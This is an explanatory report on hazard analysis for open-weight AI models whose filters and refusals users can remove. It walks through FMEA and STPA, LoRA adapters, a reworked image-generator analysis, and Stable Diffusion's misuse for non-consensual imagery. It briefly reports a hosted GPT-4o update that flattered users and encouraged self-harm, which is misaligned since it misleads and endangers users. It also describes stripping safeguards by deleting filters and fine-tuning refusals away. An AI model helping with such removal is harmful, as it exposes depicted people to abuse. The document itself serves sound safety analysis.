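# Hazard analysis of AI models whose users can remove the safeguards

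## Hazard analysis, AI pipelines and downloadable models

In safety engineering, hazard analysis means working out how a system could do harm before an accident happens. Engineers apply it to aircraft, chemical plants and hospital procedures, and lately to AI products. An analysis of an AI product usually relies on safeguards, such as a filter that blocks certain prompts or training that makes a chatbot decline certain requests. But some developers publish the model itself for anyone to download, and users can then delete the filters, retrain the model and share the result. If the analysis relied on those safeguards, it no longer accurately describes the modified model.

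### Hazards, losses and barriers

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook for working engineers, define a loss as harm to something people value, such as a death, an injury, damaged property or leaked private information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. At a nuclear power plant, the release of radioactive material is a hazard, the wind and the nearby city are part of the surroundings, and the deaths that may follow are the loss. Engineers cannot control the wind but they can prevent the release, so Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to draw the system's boundary around the parts its designers have some control over.

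For an AI image generator, one loss is the injury to a person when someone makes sexual images of them without consent (non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII). The matching hazard is that the system produces such an image. The boundary is harder to draw than at the power plant because the designers may no longer control the filters once the product is in use.

A barrier keeps one event from causing another. In Leveson and Thomas's example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, the weakened wall bursts under pressure, and fragments hit people nearby. A barrier that holds at any step prevents the injury.

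Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which the US military developed in the 1940s, examines a system part by part. In the procedure described in IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, analysts list every way each component could fail, trace what each failure would do to the whole system, and rate it for severity, likelihood and the chance that someone catches it in time. The usual method, given in the health-services paper *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, scores each rating out of ten and multiplies the three scores to get a Risk Priority Number. A severe failure (9) that happens now and then (4) and is fairly hard to notice (6) gets 216, and engineers deal with it before one that gets 60. The current international standard, IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), includes software among its examples. Leveson and Thomas object that probabilities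 of this kind assume that failures are random, and that software and people do not fail at random. When a user deletes a filter, for example, the filter has not broken, and no failure rate describes its removal.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that Leveson and Thomas teach, examines how a system is controlled. Analysts first decide which losses and hazards matter, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back. For each control action, they ask when it would be unsafe to give the command, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to end it too soon or too late. Finally, they look for what could cause each unsafe action. The method suits accidents in which no component breaks, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface because the unfolding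 legs had set off a false touchdown signal. An STPA diagram can include people and companies as well as machines. Analysts are not allowed to omit an unsafe action just because a safeguard would catch it.

### The pipeline, hosted and downloaded

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model gives useful output. The public normally uses a pipeline, meaning the model together with the parts around it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly complete pipeline for an imaginary chat assistant. An external filter, which is a separate program, first rejects and logs harmful prompts. Requests that pass go to the model, which is trained to refuse harmful requests. A second external filter checks the request and answer together and can block the answer. The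 developer also monitors accounts. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, then a ban, and in egregious cases a report to the authorities, while identity checks make it hard to return under a new name. The imaginary developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks (prompts worded to slip past the safeguards) and updates the model and filters every 24 hours.

Developers call this layering defence in depth, but some attacks still get through. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts. Still, a developer who runs the pipeline can see at least some of these failures and fix them for every user at once.

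When the developer hosts a model, it runs on computers the developer controls, and users only send requests and receive answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Many people call such models open source, though Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that many releases come without the training data or full code that the term implies. Once the weights are on a user's own machine, the user can run the model without the rest of the pipeline, including its safeguards.

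| Part | Developer hosts the model | User has downloaded it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter and output filter | Run on the developer's servers | The user may run them, switch them off or never install them |
| Refusal | In weights that users cannot reach | In weights that users can change |
| Account checks and bans | The developer decides who gets access | There is no account |
| Repairs and withdrawal | Take effect for everyone | Old copies go on working |

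In practice, the two columns overlap somewhat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of access levels, from models that no outsider can access to full publication of weights, data and code. At one intermediate level, customers can retrain a model that stays on the developer's servers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that such retraining services can override the safeguards of hosted models too. A business can also download an open-weight model, add its own filters and offer the public a complete pipeline, but it cannot control what anyone else does with the same download.

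### "It cannot" and "the safeguards stop it"

A safety argument is a case, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments available to AI developers into four families. One relies on the model reliably behaving well, and another on the word of trusted AI advisers. The other two, inability and control, matter most for downloadable models.

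In an inability argument, the developer argues that the model cannot do the harmful thing in any realistic setting. A red team, a group whose job is to attack the system, works out how people could cause harm with the model if nothing restricted them, for instance because the developer had published it. The team designs test tasks that stand in for those plans, and the developer trains the model specifically to succeed at them. The argument succeeds only if the model still fails the tasks after this training. It also depends on the red team having been about as inventive as the real attackers will be, which is difficult to show.

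A control argument is that safeguards prevent harm even though the model has a dangerous ability. The 2025 safety case for the imaginary chat assistant makes this argument, and one of its stated premises is that the safeguards "will be kept in place" for the whole deployment. A developer who hosts the model can ensure this. After a download, the premise holds only if everyone who has the file chooses to keep the safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that someone who steals the weights may bypass many of the safeguards. Its plan therefore includes security measures to keep the weights from leaving the developer, whereas an open release deliberately distributes them.

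Refusal counts as a safeguard unless there is evidence that it is hard to train away. It can be mistaken for a lack of capability because it is part of the weights that users download. But a model that refuses to answer may still be able to, and a user who can retrain the model can remove the refusal. Researchers have tried to make removal hard with tamper-resistant training.

Inability arguments still hold after a model is downloaded, but they stop holding as models become more capable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects developers to rely on them early and lose them as models cross dangerous capability thresholds. This concerns open-weight models too, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated were less than a year behind the best closed models.

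### Fine-tuning and adapters

The resources needed to change a downloaded model depend on how the user fine-tunes it, or trains it further on a small set of new examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and produces a new file as large as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a method that needs far fewer resources.

Much of a model consists of large tables of numbers, or matrices, which multiply whatever passes through them. Take one such matrix, W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W frozen and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the adapted model can use

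W + BA

wherever the original used W. The number r is the rank. It is small, and it limits how complicated a change BA can express. Hu and colleagues guessed that the change a new task requires is simple enough to fit within that limit. Their tests on several language models bore the guess out: LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning, or better.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the combined size of the two thin matrices as r × (d + k), the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs, while the full matrix has d × k numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, the thin matrices have 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the full matrix's 16,777,216. The saving over a whole model can be larger, because the person doing the training need not adapt every matrix. Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new version of GPT-3, a language model with 175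 billion weights, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The base model and a hundred adapted versions together then take up about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes.

The small file is an adapter, which many users call "a LoRA", and it works only with a base model. A user either loads it beside the base model or adds BA to W once and saves the sum as a single file. Both results are derivatives, meaning modified versions of a released model. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes the growing number of ready-made adapters on Civitai and Hugging Face, two platforms where people upload and download models. An adapter may give a model a drawing style, a medical vocabulary or the face of a particular person, or it may remove refusals, and the arithmetic is the same in each case.

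### What changes when the weights are public

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list the ways a developer loses control of a model by publishing its weights. Users can trivially disable external filters. They can also change the model's weights or internal workings so that its safeguards fail or harmful abilities appear. Enough training on enough data defeats any safeguard, so defences can only make tampering more laborious. Copies spread fast and nobody can recall them, and no central operator watches for misuse or shuts out the people responsible. Derivatives also pass between many people, often in several countries, which makes it harder to assign responsibility for harm and leaves researchers unsure who uses which models.

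Two OpenAI releases show that a developer loses the ability to recall a model once it publishes the weights. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It gave up this option for gpt-oss-120b when it published the model's weights that August, and Casper and colleagues counted more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone. Because copies easily cross borders, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open weights as a shared international concern.

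Add-on filters still have some value. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes them as trivial to disable but useful against accidents and unsophisticated users, and as ready-made components for businesses that build on the model. A developer who cannot roll back a release can still slow its spread by halting downloads. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal from hosting platforms as a significant barrier for many casual users.

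Casual users can obtain a model without safeguards even if they can't remove the safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues grant that retraining the largest models takes hardware and expertise that only well-resourced groups have. But one such group can strip the safeguards and publish the derivative, which ordinary users can then download ready to run. An analyst who scores the hazard by the skill of a typical user will therefore underestimate it, because less skilled users can run what the most skilled users publish. Some derivatives lose their safeguards without any ill intent, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals.

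### Why developers publish weights anyway

One reason to release a model's weights is to support research. Some work on how models function internally requires the weights, which a chat window or programming interface does not provide. With them, outsiders can look for biases and security flaws, check a developer's claims about capability and safety, and attack the model with the tools a real adversary would use. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent safety researchers study a model near the frontier. To repeat the original training, researchers would also need the data and code.

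Open-weight models can also protect privacy. A hospital can run one on its own machines, so that patient records never reach an outside company. A user without a reliable internet connection can run one offline. The ability to adapt a model matters most to people whom large developers do not serve. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A small group can start from published weights and fine-tune a model for a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes at a tiny fraction of that cost.

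Open-weight models spread power more widely. The UK AI Security Institute credits them with reducing market concentration. Tse and colleagues add that these models let communities in developing regions study and shape the technology, and give more people a say in how it is evaluated and governed. Security teams can run and modify the models on their own infrastructure without depending on a handful of suppliers.

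The size of these benefits is harder to establish. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models and had to rely on indirect evidence, such as the nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects that the code-sharing site GitHub counted in 2024, up 98% in a year. The long list of benefits in Tse and colleagues comes partly from Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. But the case for research access and local use does not depend on an economic estimate, since both clearly require the model file.

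A developer cannot allow those uses while preventing harmful ones, because researchers need the same access as people who remove the model's refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore makes its judgement depend on capability, saying that the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk where models are not capable enough to be dangerous. A developer who relies on that condition is making an inability argument, and has to show that the model would still not be dangerous after the best-equipped user had retrained it.

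## A 2023 hazard analysis of an image generator, redone with removable filters

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a position paper, says that developers seldom carry out an FMEA or an STPA on products that use machine learning, and argues that they should. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) did both for a text-to-image generator in *Beyond the ML Model*. Their example product has one filter before the model and one after it, both controlled by the company that offers the product. On a downloaded copy, the user controls both filters, which changes most of the results of the analyses.

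### The original analysis

Rismani and colleagues at McGill University and Google Research first studied how people make and use image generators. They held three 90-minute workshops with 15 professional artists from six countries, who described how they used the models and what harm they thought might result. They also interviewed eight people in the industry for an hour each. Some had built or evaluated the models, and others had written or managed public demos. The researchers then analysed three stages of a product's life, which they called scopes.

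| Scope | What it covers | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Turning source data into a training set | 22 | 22 |
| Integration | Combining the model with its filters in a public demo | 14 | 16 |
| Use | A filmmaker using the demo to plan a video for a client | 11 | 9 |

The lead author did one FMEA and one STPA for each scope, spending 10 to 12 hours on each of the six analyses, and three co-authors commented on drafts. Even this modest effort revealed problems that the researchers had not seen discussed before. For example, a filter that removes non-English text from the training data may also remove new English words. Many new words come from marginalised groups, so the model may be unable to draw what artists from those groups ask for.

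Rismani and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. None of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and the developers they interviewed did not take part in the analysis. They caution that different assumptions would produce different failures and hazards. One assumption is that the company's filters stay in place, which was obvious for a demo running on the company's servers.

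### Two filters and the teams that control them

The demo in the integration scope has three parts, each with one function. A prompt filter blocks requests for adult content, the model draws 16 images for each prompt, and an output filter checks those images for adult content. Real demos may have more filters, but Rismani and colleagues assumed two to keep the example small.

For the FMEA they asked how each function could stop working, work only in part, get worse over time or do too much. This gave three to five failure modes per function, 14 in all. They published scores for three, all of which concern the prompt filter:

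- Nobody updates the filter, so it stops catching new offensive language. Severity 6, occurrence 7 and detection 7 give a Risk Priority Number of 294. (A high detection score means that the failure is hard to notice.)
- The filter misses some other languages, such as Arabic written in Latin letters. This also scores 294.
- The filter blocks harmless prompts because their wording resembles that of harmful ones. This scores 7 × 5 × 7 = 245.

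In each case the company would learn of the failure when its product team read users' feedback. The researchers also mention other failures, including slow image generation, which mostly damages the company's reputation, and filters that follow one group's social norms and work badly for everyone else.

The STPA begins with six losses, which Rismani and colleagues derived from what artists and developers said they valued: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. In the integration scope, these losses can occur if the demo generates an image that does not match the prompt, generates no image, or generates something unsafe, such as adult content. None of the six losses covers harm to someone whom a user depicts in a sexual image, although the researchers mention non-consensual sexual imagery when they discuss training data. An analysis of NCII has to add that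 loss, because the person depicted is neither an artist nor a developer and may never have heard of the product.

Two teams control the three parts. A "responsible ML team" has two control actions for each filter: setting the threshold at which it blocks something and designing a new filter when the old one is inadequate. The product team has two more: setting the model's parameters when fine-tuning it for the demo and limiting what the model may draw. The researchers found 16 ways in which these six actions could be unsafe. The responsible ML team might leave an old threshold in place, choose a bad one, finish a new filter after the launch, or design one that blocks most of what users want to draw. Because the work is divided, the product team adjusts the model without seeing what the output filter catches, so it can set the wrong limits and not find out.

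None of the rows in the published tables describes a user removing a filter. The tables give three of the 14 failure modes and eight of the 16 unsafe control actions, though the table of control actions is captioned as the full list. Every entry begins with a decision or an oversight inside the company. Rismani and colleagues discuss the complete loss of a filter, but as a malfunction. A user appears only in the third scope, as the filmmaker, whose only control action over the demo is to type prompts. The analysis covers prompts that the filter blocks, prompts that produce dull pictures, prompts with the words in the wrong order, and a filmmaker who gives up too soon. It shows the demo as one box, with no separate filters inside it that the filmmaker could reach.

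This is reasonable for a hosted demo. Rismani and colleagues had in mind demos "such as those released by Stability AI and OpenAI", and a visitor to either company's website could do little except enter prompts. But Stability AI had also published the weights of its generator, Stable Diffusion. Users who downloaded it could delete the filter that came with it, so the download needs a different control diagram from the website.

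### Scoring a filter that the user can delete

Suppose the company also offers its generator for download, with both filters included. All the scores in this reworking are illustrative except the 294, which comes from Rismani and colleagues.

On the company's servers, losing the output filter is severe (9), since the model may then give users sexual images of real people. The loss is unlikely (2), because the server sends every image through the filter, and staff would probably notice it in the logs (3). The score is therefore 9 × 2 × 3 = 54. Blocking harmless prompts scores 245, so a team that worked from the highest score down would address that problem long before it checked what happens without the output filter.

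The severity is still 9 on downloaded copies. Somebody is almost certain to remove the filter (10), and the company has no way to notice (10). The score rises to 900 out of a possible 1,000.

| Failure | Company's servers | Downloaded copies | Why the score changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter does not run | 9 × 2 × 3 = 54 | 9 × 10 × 10 = 900 | Users can delete it and the company cannot tell |
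| Prompt filter does not run | 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 | 9 × 10 × 10 = 900 | The output filter has probably gone as well |
| Prompt filter is out of date | 6 × 7 × 7 = 294 | 6 × 9 × 10 = 540 | Updates reach only the users who install them |

FMEA normally considers one failure at a time, so the loss of the prompt filter is rated 6, a moderate severity, on the assumption that the output filter still works. The rating rises to 9 for a downloaded copy because a person who removes one filter will usually remove the other too.

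The occurrence score of 10 can be challenged because it covers all the copies together, and someone will almost certainly remove the filters from at least one. A design studio that wants the filters may well keep them, so an occurrence score of 3 would be fairer for its copy, giving 9 × 3 × 10 = 270. The analysts must therefore decide whose copy they are scoring. Both occurrence scores reflect how many people want the filter gone rather than a failure rate in the ordinary sense, which is why Leveson and Thomas object to scoring software and people in this way.

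To lower a Risk Priority Number, a team has to lower one of its three factors. After the release, the developer has little influence over how often users remove the filter and cannot improve detection on machines it does not run. That leaves severity, which the developer can lower only by changing what the model can draw. The data-processing scope is therefore more important for a downloaded model than for a hosted one. The highest score that Rismani and colleagues published, 315, is for a filter whose wrong threshold lets sensitive data into the training set. Users cannot delete a training-data filter from the package, because it is applied before the release, so they would have to train the missing ability back into the model.

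### The control diagram after a download

STPA handles deliberate removal more easily because the analyst works out who can do what and needs no failure rate. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applies the method to the most capable AI systems and avoids the word "accident" to cover deliberate misuse. Mylius argues that a control diagram makes it easier to see which control actions a change in circumstances affects. Downloading the image generator is such a change, and it affects all six control actions.

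| Control action or feedback | Company's demo | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Set the thresholds of both filters | Responsible ML team | User |
| Design new filters | Responsible ML team, which can also put them into service | The team can publish them, and the user decides whether to install them |
| Set the model's parameters and limits | Product team | Anyone who fine-tunes the model |
| Learn what users are doing | Company sees requests, blocked images and complaints | Company sees only what people choose to report |
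| Withdraw the model | Company | Nobody, for copies that users already have |

The new analysis adds three controllers to the original diagram. The user runs the model and chooses whether to keep the filters. A modifier strips the filters or fine-tunes the model, then shares the modified version. The hosting platform decides which files to accept, how to label them and which to take down. One person can be both user and modifier. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that fine-tuning blurs the distinction between users and producers of AI, which also makes it harder to determine who is legally responsible for a modified system.

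The STPA questions that applied to the responsible ML team now apply to the platform. It may fail to remove an adapter used to make NCII. It may act after thousands of people have saved the file, or take the file down and let it return a week later. It may also remove a derivative that only researchers were using. The platform makes these decisions with poor feedback, because it can count downloads, read descriptions and receive complaints but does not see the images people make at home. The person shown in an image can complain only after finding out that the image exists.

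The developer's one remaining powerful control action is the decision to publish. Publishing can be unsafe, and can't be reversed, if the model draws NCII well and the developer relies on the filters to prevent it, or if the developer hasn't yet tested the model without the filters.

According to Mylius, one cause of unsafe actions is a faulty process model, meaning that the controller has a wrong or outdated picture of what it controls. A developer who counts the filters as barriers in every copy of the generator makes this mistake. The filters existed when the developer tested the product and still exist on its own servers, so checking its own systems would not reveal the error.

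These additions take little ingenuity once the user is in the diagram, but many developers never draw one. Mylius found that the leading AI companies' safety frameworks mention expert workshops and internal discussions but describe no systematic way of finding hazards, and Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. One objection is that a systematic analysis takes too much work. Mylius responds with a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that would probably have led to at least four fewer major incidents had they been discovered earlier. The trial concerned the reliability of a service, so it shows that the workload is manageable but not that the method finds misuse equally well.

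### Why two filters can fail together

Two filters in a row look much safer than one. Suppose that the prompt filter misses 10% of harmful requests and the output filter misses 5% of harmful images. Suppose also that the misses are independent, so that a request which gets past the first filter is no more likely than any other to get past the second. Then 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%, of harmful requests succeed. (These figures are illustrative, like the scores.)

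Now let f be the share of harmful requests that people send to copies with neither filter. If the model carries out every request that nothing blocks, the share of harmful requests that succeed is

f + (1 − f) × 0.005.

When f is 1%, about 1.5% of requests succeed, three times as many as before. When f is 20%, about 20% succeed. The last column of the table shows what happens if engineers halve the miss rates of both filters.

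| Harmful requests sent to unfiltered copies | Success with miss rates of 10% and 5% | Success with miss rates of 5% and 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 20.4% | 20.1% |

The better filters prevent three quarters of the remaining harm if everyone uses them, but they make little difference if a fifth of harmful requests avoid them, because those requests would succeed even if the filters were perfect. Once f, the share of harmful requests that avoid the filters, reaches about 0.5%, or one in 200, removal lets through as many harmful requests as the filters miss.

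That point may come sooner than it seems, because f measures requests, not people. Users who want what the filters block have the strongest reason to remove them. If only 1% of users remove the filters, but each of them sends 25 times as many harmful requests as an ordinary user, they account for about 20% of all harmful requests. The worst row of the table could therefore apply even if a survey found that 99% of users had left the filters on.

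An analyst who multiplies the two filters' failure rates can underestimate the risk even if each rate is accurate. With f at 20%, the prompt filter fails to stop 28% of all harmful requests, made up of the 20% that never pass through it and a tenth of the remaining 80%. By the same reasoning, the output filter fails to stop 24%. Multiplying the two gives 6.7%, a third of the true figure of 20.4%. The multiplication is wrong because a single act removed both filters, so their failures are not independent.

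Engineers call this a common cause failure, and it also occurs in machinery. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), or ISO 14119, is the international standard for interlocks, devices that keep a machine from running while its guard is open. It includes examples of using switches with different mechanical actions, so that one fault is less likely to disable them all. That kind of variety does not help against a user who deletes files, because a third filter built on an entirely different principle would still be in the same package and just as easy to delete.

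Sharing makes f grow, because everyone who downloads a stripped copy has an unfiltered model. Removals on different computers are therefore not independent of each other, just as the failures of the two filters were not. Limiting sharing can therefore achieve more than improving the filters. If a platform's takedowns cut f from 20% to 10%, the share of harmful requests that succeed falls to about 10%.

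The formula also assumed that the model can do whatever a user asks. If it could carry out only a tenth of the harmful requests, every figure in the table would be a tenth as large, and the 20.4% would become about 2%. This reduction applies equally to copies with the filters removed, and it lasts until someone trains the missing ability into the model and shares that version.

### Machine guards and foreseeable misuse

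A machine-safety engineer might reply that workers have always bypassed safeguards and that the standards already deal with it. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 12100, 2010) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". EU machinery law requires manufacturers to consider both intended use and such misuse in their risk analysis, according to *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a note from KAN, the German commission on occupational safety standards. ISO's draft revision of the standard places the subject under hazard identification, at the start of the work.

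ISO's interlock standard defines "defeat" as a reasonably foreseeable action, by hand or with readily available objects such as coins, tape and spare keys, that disables or bypasses an interlock. The standard also has a chapter on designing machines so that operators have less motive to defeat the interlock. By these rules, a hazard analysis of a downloadable image generator would be incomplete if it left out users who delete the filters.

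A German survey suggests how predictable it is that workers will defeat the safeguards on machines. For DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, the research institute of the German accident insurers questioned 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them workplace-safety professionals. On average they estimated that workers had defeated the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 10% permanently and the rest for particular tasks. In wood and metal firms the estimate was 39.6%. Of the respondents, 25.7% knew of an accident that had resulted. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news summary of the survey, puts the number of resulting injuries at around 10,000 a year, some of them fatal.

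These are estimates, not inspection results, and people who have seen a lot of tampering may have been more inclined to answer. In an earlier study reported by DGUV, about 1,000 experts judged that tampering affected at least 37% of stationary industrial machines. The two studies questioned different people, so the drop from 37% to 27.2% is weak evidence of progress, although 57.3% of the later respondents thought tampering had become less common over ten years. In a small British study for HSE, the workplace-safety regulator, managers and operators of computer-controlled machine tools regarded tampering as normal.

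Most of these workers were trying to get a job done. Respondents to the DGUV survey most often named troubleshooting and clearing faults (63.3%) as the tasks for which people defeat safeguards, followed by setting up and repairing machines. People defeated movable guards, which get in the way, far more often than light barriers and similar devices, which mostly do not. Safety engineers have concluded that they should look for the motive. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a method that ranks a company's machines by their incentives to bypass and then tries to remove them. Mining Report's *Playing Dangerously with Fire* is stricter and holds that nobody should operate a machine that gives its users a strong incentive to tamper.

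This part of the comparison applies well to image generators. Rismani and colleagues had already found a reason to remove filters, though they did not follow it up. They described filters that block harmless prompts and a filmmaker who cannot get an image for a client. A filmmaker with a downloaded copy can solve that problem by deleting the filter. If enough artists want to do so, somebody will publish a copy without the filter, and people who want to make NCII can download it too. Reducing overblocking therefore removes one of the legitimate reasons for making such copies. It does nothing about users who intend harm, who have few counterparts in the factory surveys.

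### What does not carry over to software

Defeating a machine's guard affects only that machine. If workers have defeated the guards on 272 of a plant's 1,000 machines, somebody had to tamper with each of the 272. But any number of people can use one copy of an image generator whose filters have been removed. The closest parallel in the machinery standards is a copied master key. ISO lists uncontrolled spare keys and master keys among the readily available objects that can defeat certain interlocks, and has a section on copying keys. A copied master key can open many locks, but its holder still has to go to each machine.

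Factories also have supervisors. ISO expects the user of a machine to provide supervision, training and safe working procedures, among other protective measures, and these three depend on there being an employer. Supervision seems to make defeating less common. In the DGUV survey, safeguards were defeated on 33% of machines at companies whose managers tolerated it, against 22.9% where managers did not. A business that builds a service on an open-weight model can supervise its staff in the same way. A person with a copy at home has no supervisor, and neither does the modifier who supplied it.

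The victims also differ. A worker who opens a guard to clear a jam is often the one who gets hurt, which is some reason for caution. Someone who makes NCII runs no comparable physical risk, and the harm falls on a person who had no part in the decision. Machines with permanently defeated guards are a partial parallel. DGUV considers them especially dangerous because they endanger people who do not know that the guard no longer works. Similarly, a small company could build a public service on a derivative of an image generator without realising that an earlier modifier had removed the filters.

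When DGUV asked what would help most, 72.4% of respondents chose intelligent safeguards, which include control systems that can detect when someone has defeated a guard. Users of a downloaded pipeline could delete such a detector, just as they could delete the filters.

The order in which engineers choose safety measures is more useful. ISO defines an inherently safe design measure as one that removes a hazard or reduces its risk by changing the machine itself, without guards, and reserves safeguards for what such design cannot deal with. A lathe has to spin to cut metal, so its designers will always need a guard. An image generator can be useful to a filmmaker without being able to draw explicit images, so its designers can leave that ability out. However, a user with a small set of images and an adapter may be able to restore it, whereas the buyer of a lathe cannot easily turn it into a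 different machine.

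## Stable Diffusion 1 and 2: a detachable filter against filtered training data

In August 2022 Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1, an image generator that could draw sexual content, and relied on rules and an output filter to limit misuse. This amounted to a control argument. In November it published Stable Diffusion 2 after removing adult images from the training data, which came closer to an inability argument. Anyone could download either version, so how people used them is some evidence of how much filtering the training data achieves once users can delete every other filter.

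### Four safeguards on version 1

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) looks back at the 2022 release for lessons about newer video generators. It lists four measures that came with the release: a licence, a user agreement, a beta test and an output filter.

The licence was *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), from CompVis, the Munich research group that had led the work on the model. Users promise not to break the law with the model, exploit minors or harass anyone, and they must impose the same terms on anyone they give a copy to. The list of forbidden uses does not mention sexual images of adults, so the licensor would have to rely on the clauses about harassment, harmful falsehoods or local law to act against them. The licensor also reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but has no connection to a file running on a home computer. Kamachee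 and colleagues call such terms effectively unenforceable for an open-weight model.

A user agreement binds only the people who accept it. Applicants for the Stable Diffusion weights had to give an email address and a reason for wanting them, according to Casper, Christoffersen and Yew's *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*. Just over a thousand researchers had access by mid-August, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), and approved applicants were to follow on 22 August. Somebody leaked the weights a few days before then, and people who had not accepted the agreement used them to make sexual deepfakes of celebrities. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*, is dated 17 August. Hugging Face dropped the sign-up in September.

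More than 10,000 beta testers were making 1.7 million images a day, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. But a beta test protects people only if the developer looks for the harm in question and then changes the product, and Kamachee and colleagues found no report that this one included red-teaming for NCII. Testers who only typed prompts would also have missed what the model could do after fine-tuning.

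Only the output filter could block an image. Stability AI said in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that the filter was on by default, that users could "readily" adjust its settings, and that it removed images the user might not want. Someone trying to make NCII would want those images and could switch the filter off. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* also focuses on the viewer, listing among the misuses "Sexual content without consent of the people who might see it". It has a separate entry on impersonation, but none on the consent of people depicted in sexual images. A year later, Rismani and colleagues' six losses had much the same gap.

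Users with no interest in sexual images also had a reason to remove the filter, because its false positive rate was so high that *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) avoided using it to classify images in an experiment. The developers warn in their model card that the training data contain adult material and that the model is "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms".

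OECD's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation* (2022) reports that by 24 August Reddit had banned several forums that were sharing sexual images made with the model, including fake nudes of celebrities. Kamachee and colleagues describe the misuse then spreading from celebrities to private people, as new tools let users adapt the model to depict anyone from a few ordinary photographs. They cite ActiveFence, a company that monitors online abuse, which found that threads about making NCII of private people rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023. That figure covers every tool, so Stable Diffusion's share of the increase is unknown.

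### DALL-E 2 stayed on OpenAI's servers

OpenAI had released a comparable generator, DALL-E 2, in April 2022, but only through its own website. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew count ten protective measures, including filtering prompts and images, making users register, and banning those who sent too many suspicious requests. They knew of no clear case in which anyone had made particularly offensive images with DALL-E 2, and they had seen posts by people who lost their accounts after trying.

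*DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that users had made more than 3 million images after the first month. OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations and closed the accounts. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, that would be at most about 1,500 flagged images and 450 violations. These early users were a small group OpenAI trusted, and the count includes only images its systems flagged. Stability AI could not have compiled such a figure for downloaded copies of Stable Diffusion.

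Researchers later got some sexual content past DALL-E 2's safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used the model at scale to make non-consensual intimate imagery of particular people. Hosting a model does not always prevent large-scale misuse. In the winter of 2025–26, users of xAI's hosted model Grok generated as many as 7,751 sexualised images an hour, which Kamachee and colleagues blame on insufficient safety controls.

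OpenAI had also filtered sexual images out of DALL-E 2's training data, which complicates the comparison with Stable Diffusion 1. DALL-E 2 may have resisted misuse because OpenAI controlled the server, because the model had learned little about sexual content, or both. Stable Diffusion 2 helps to separate the two explanations because its training data was filtered but users could run it on their own computers.

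### What Stability AI changed in version 2

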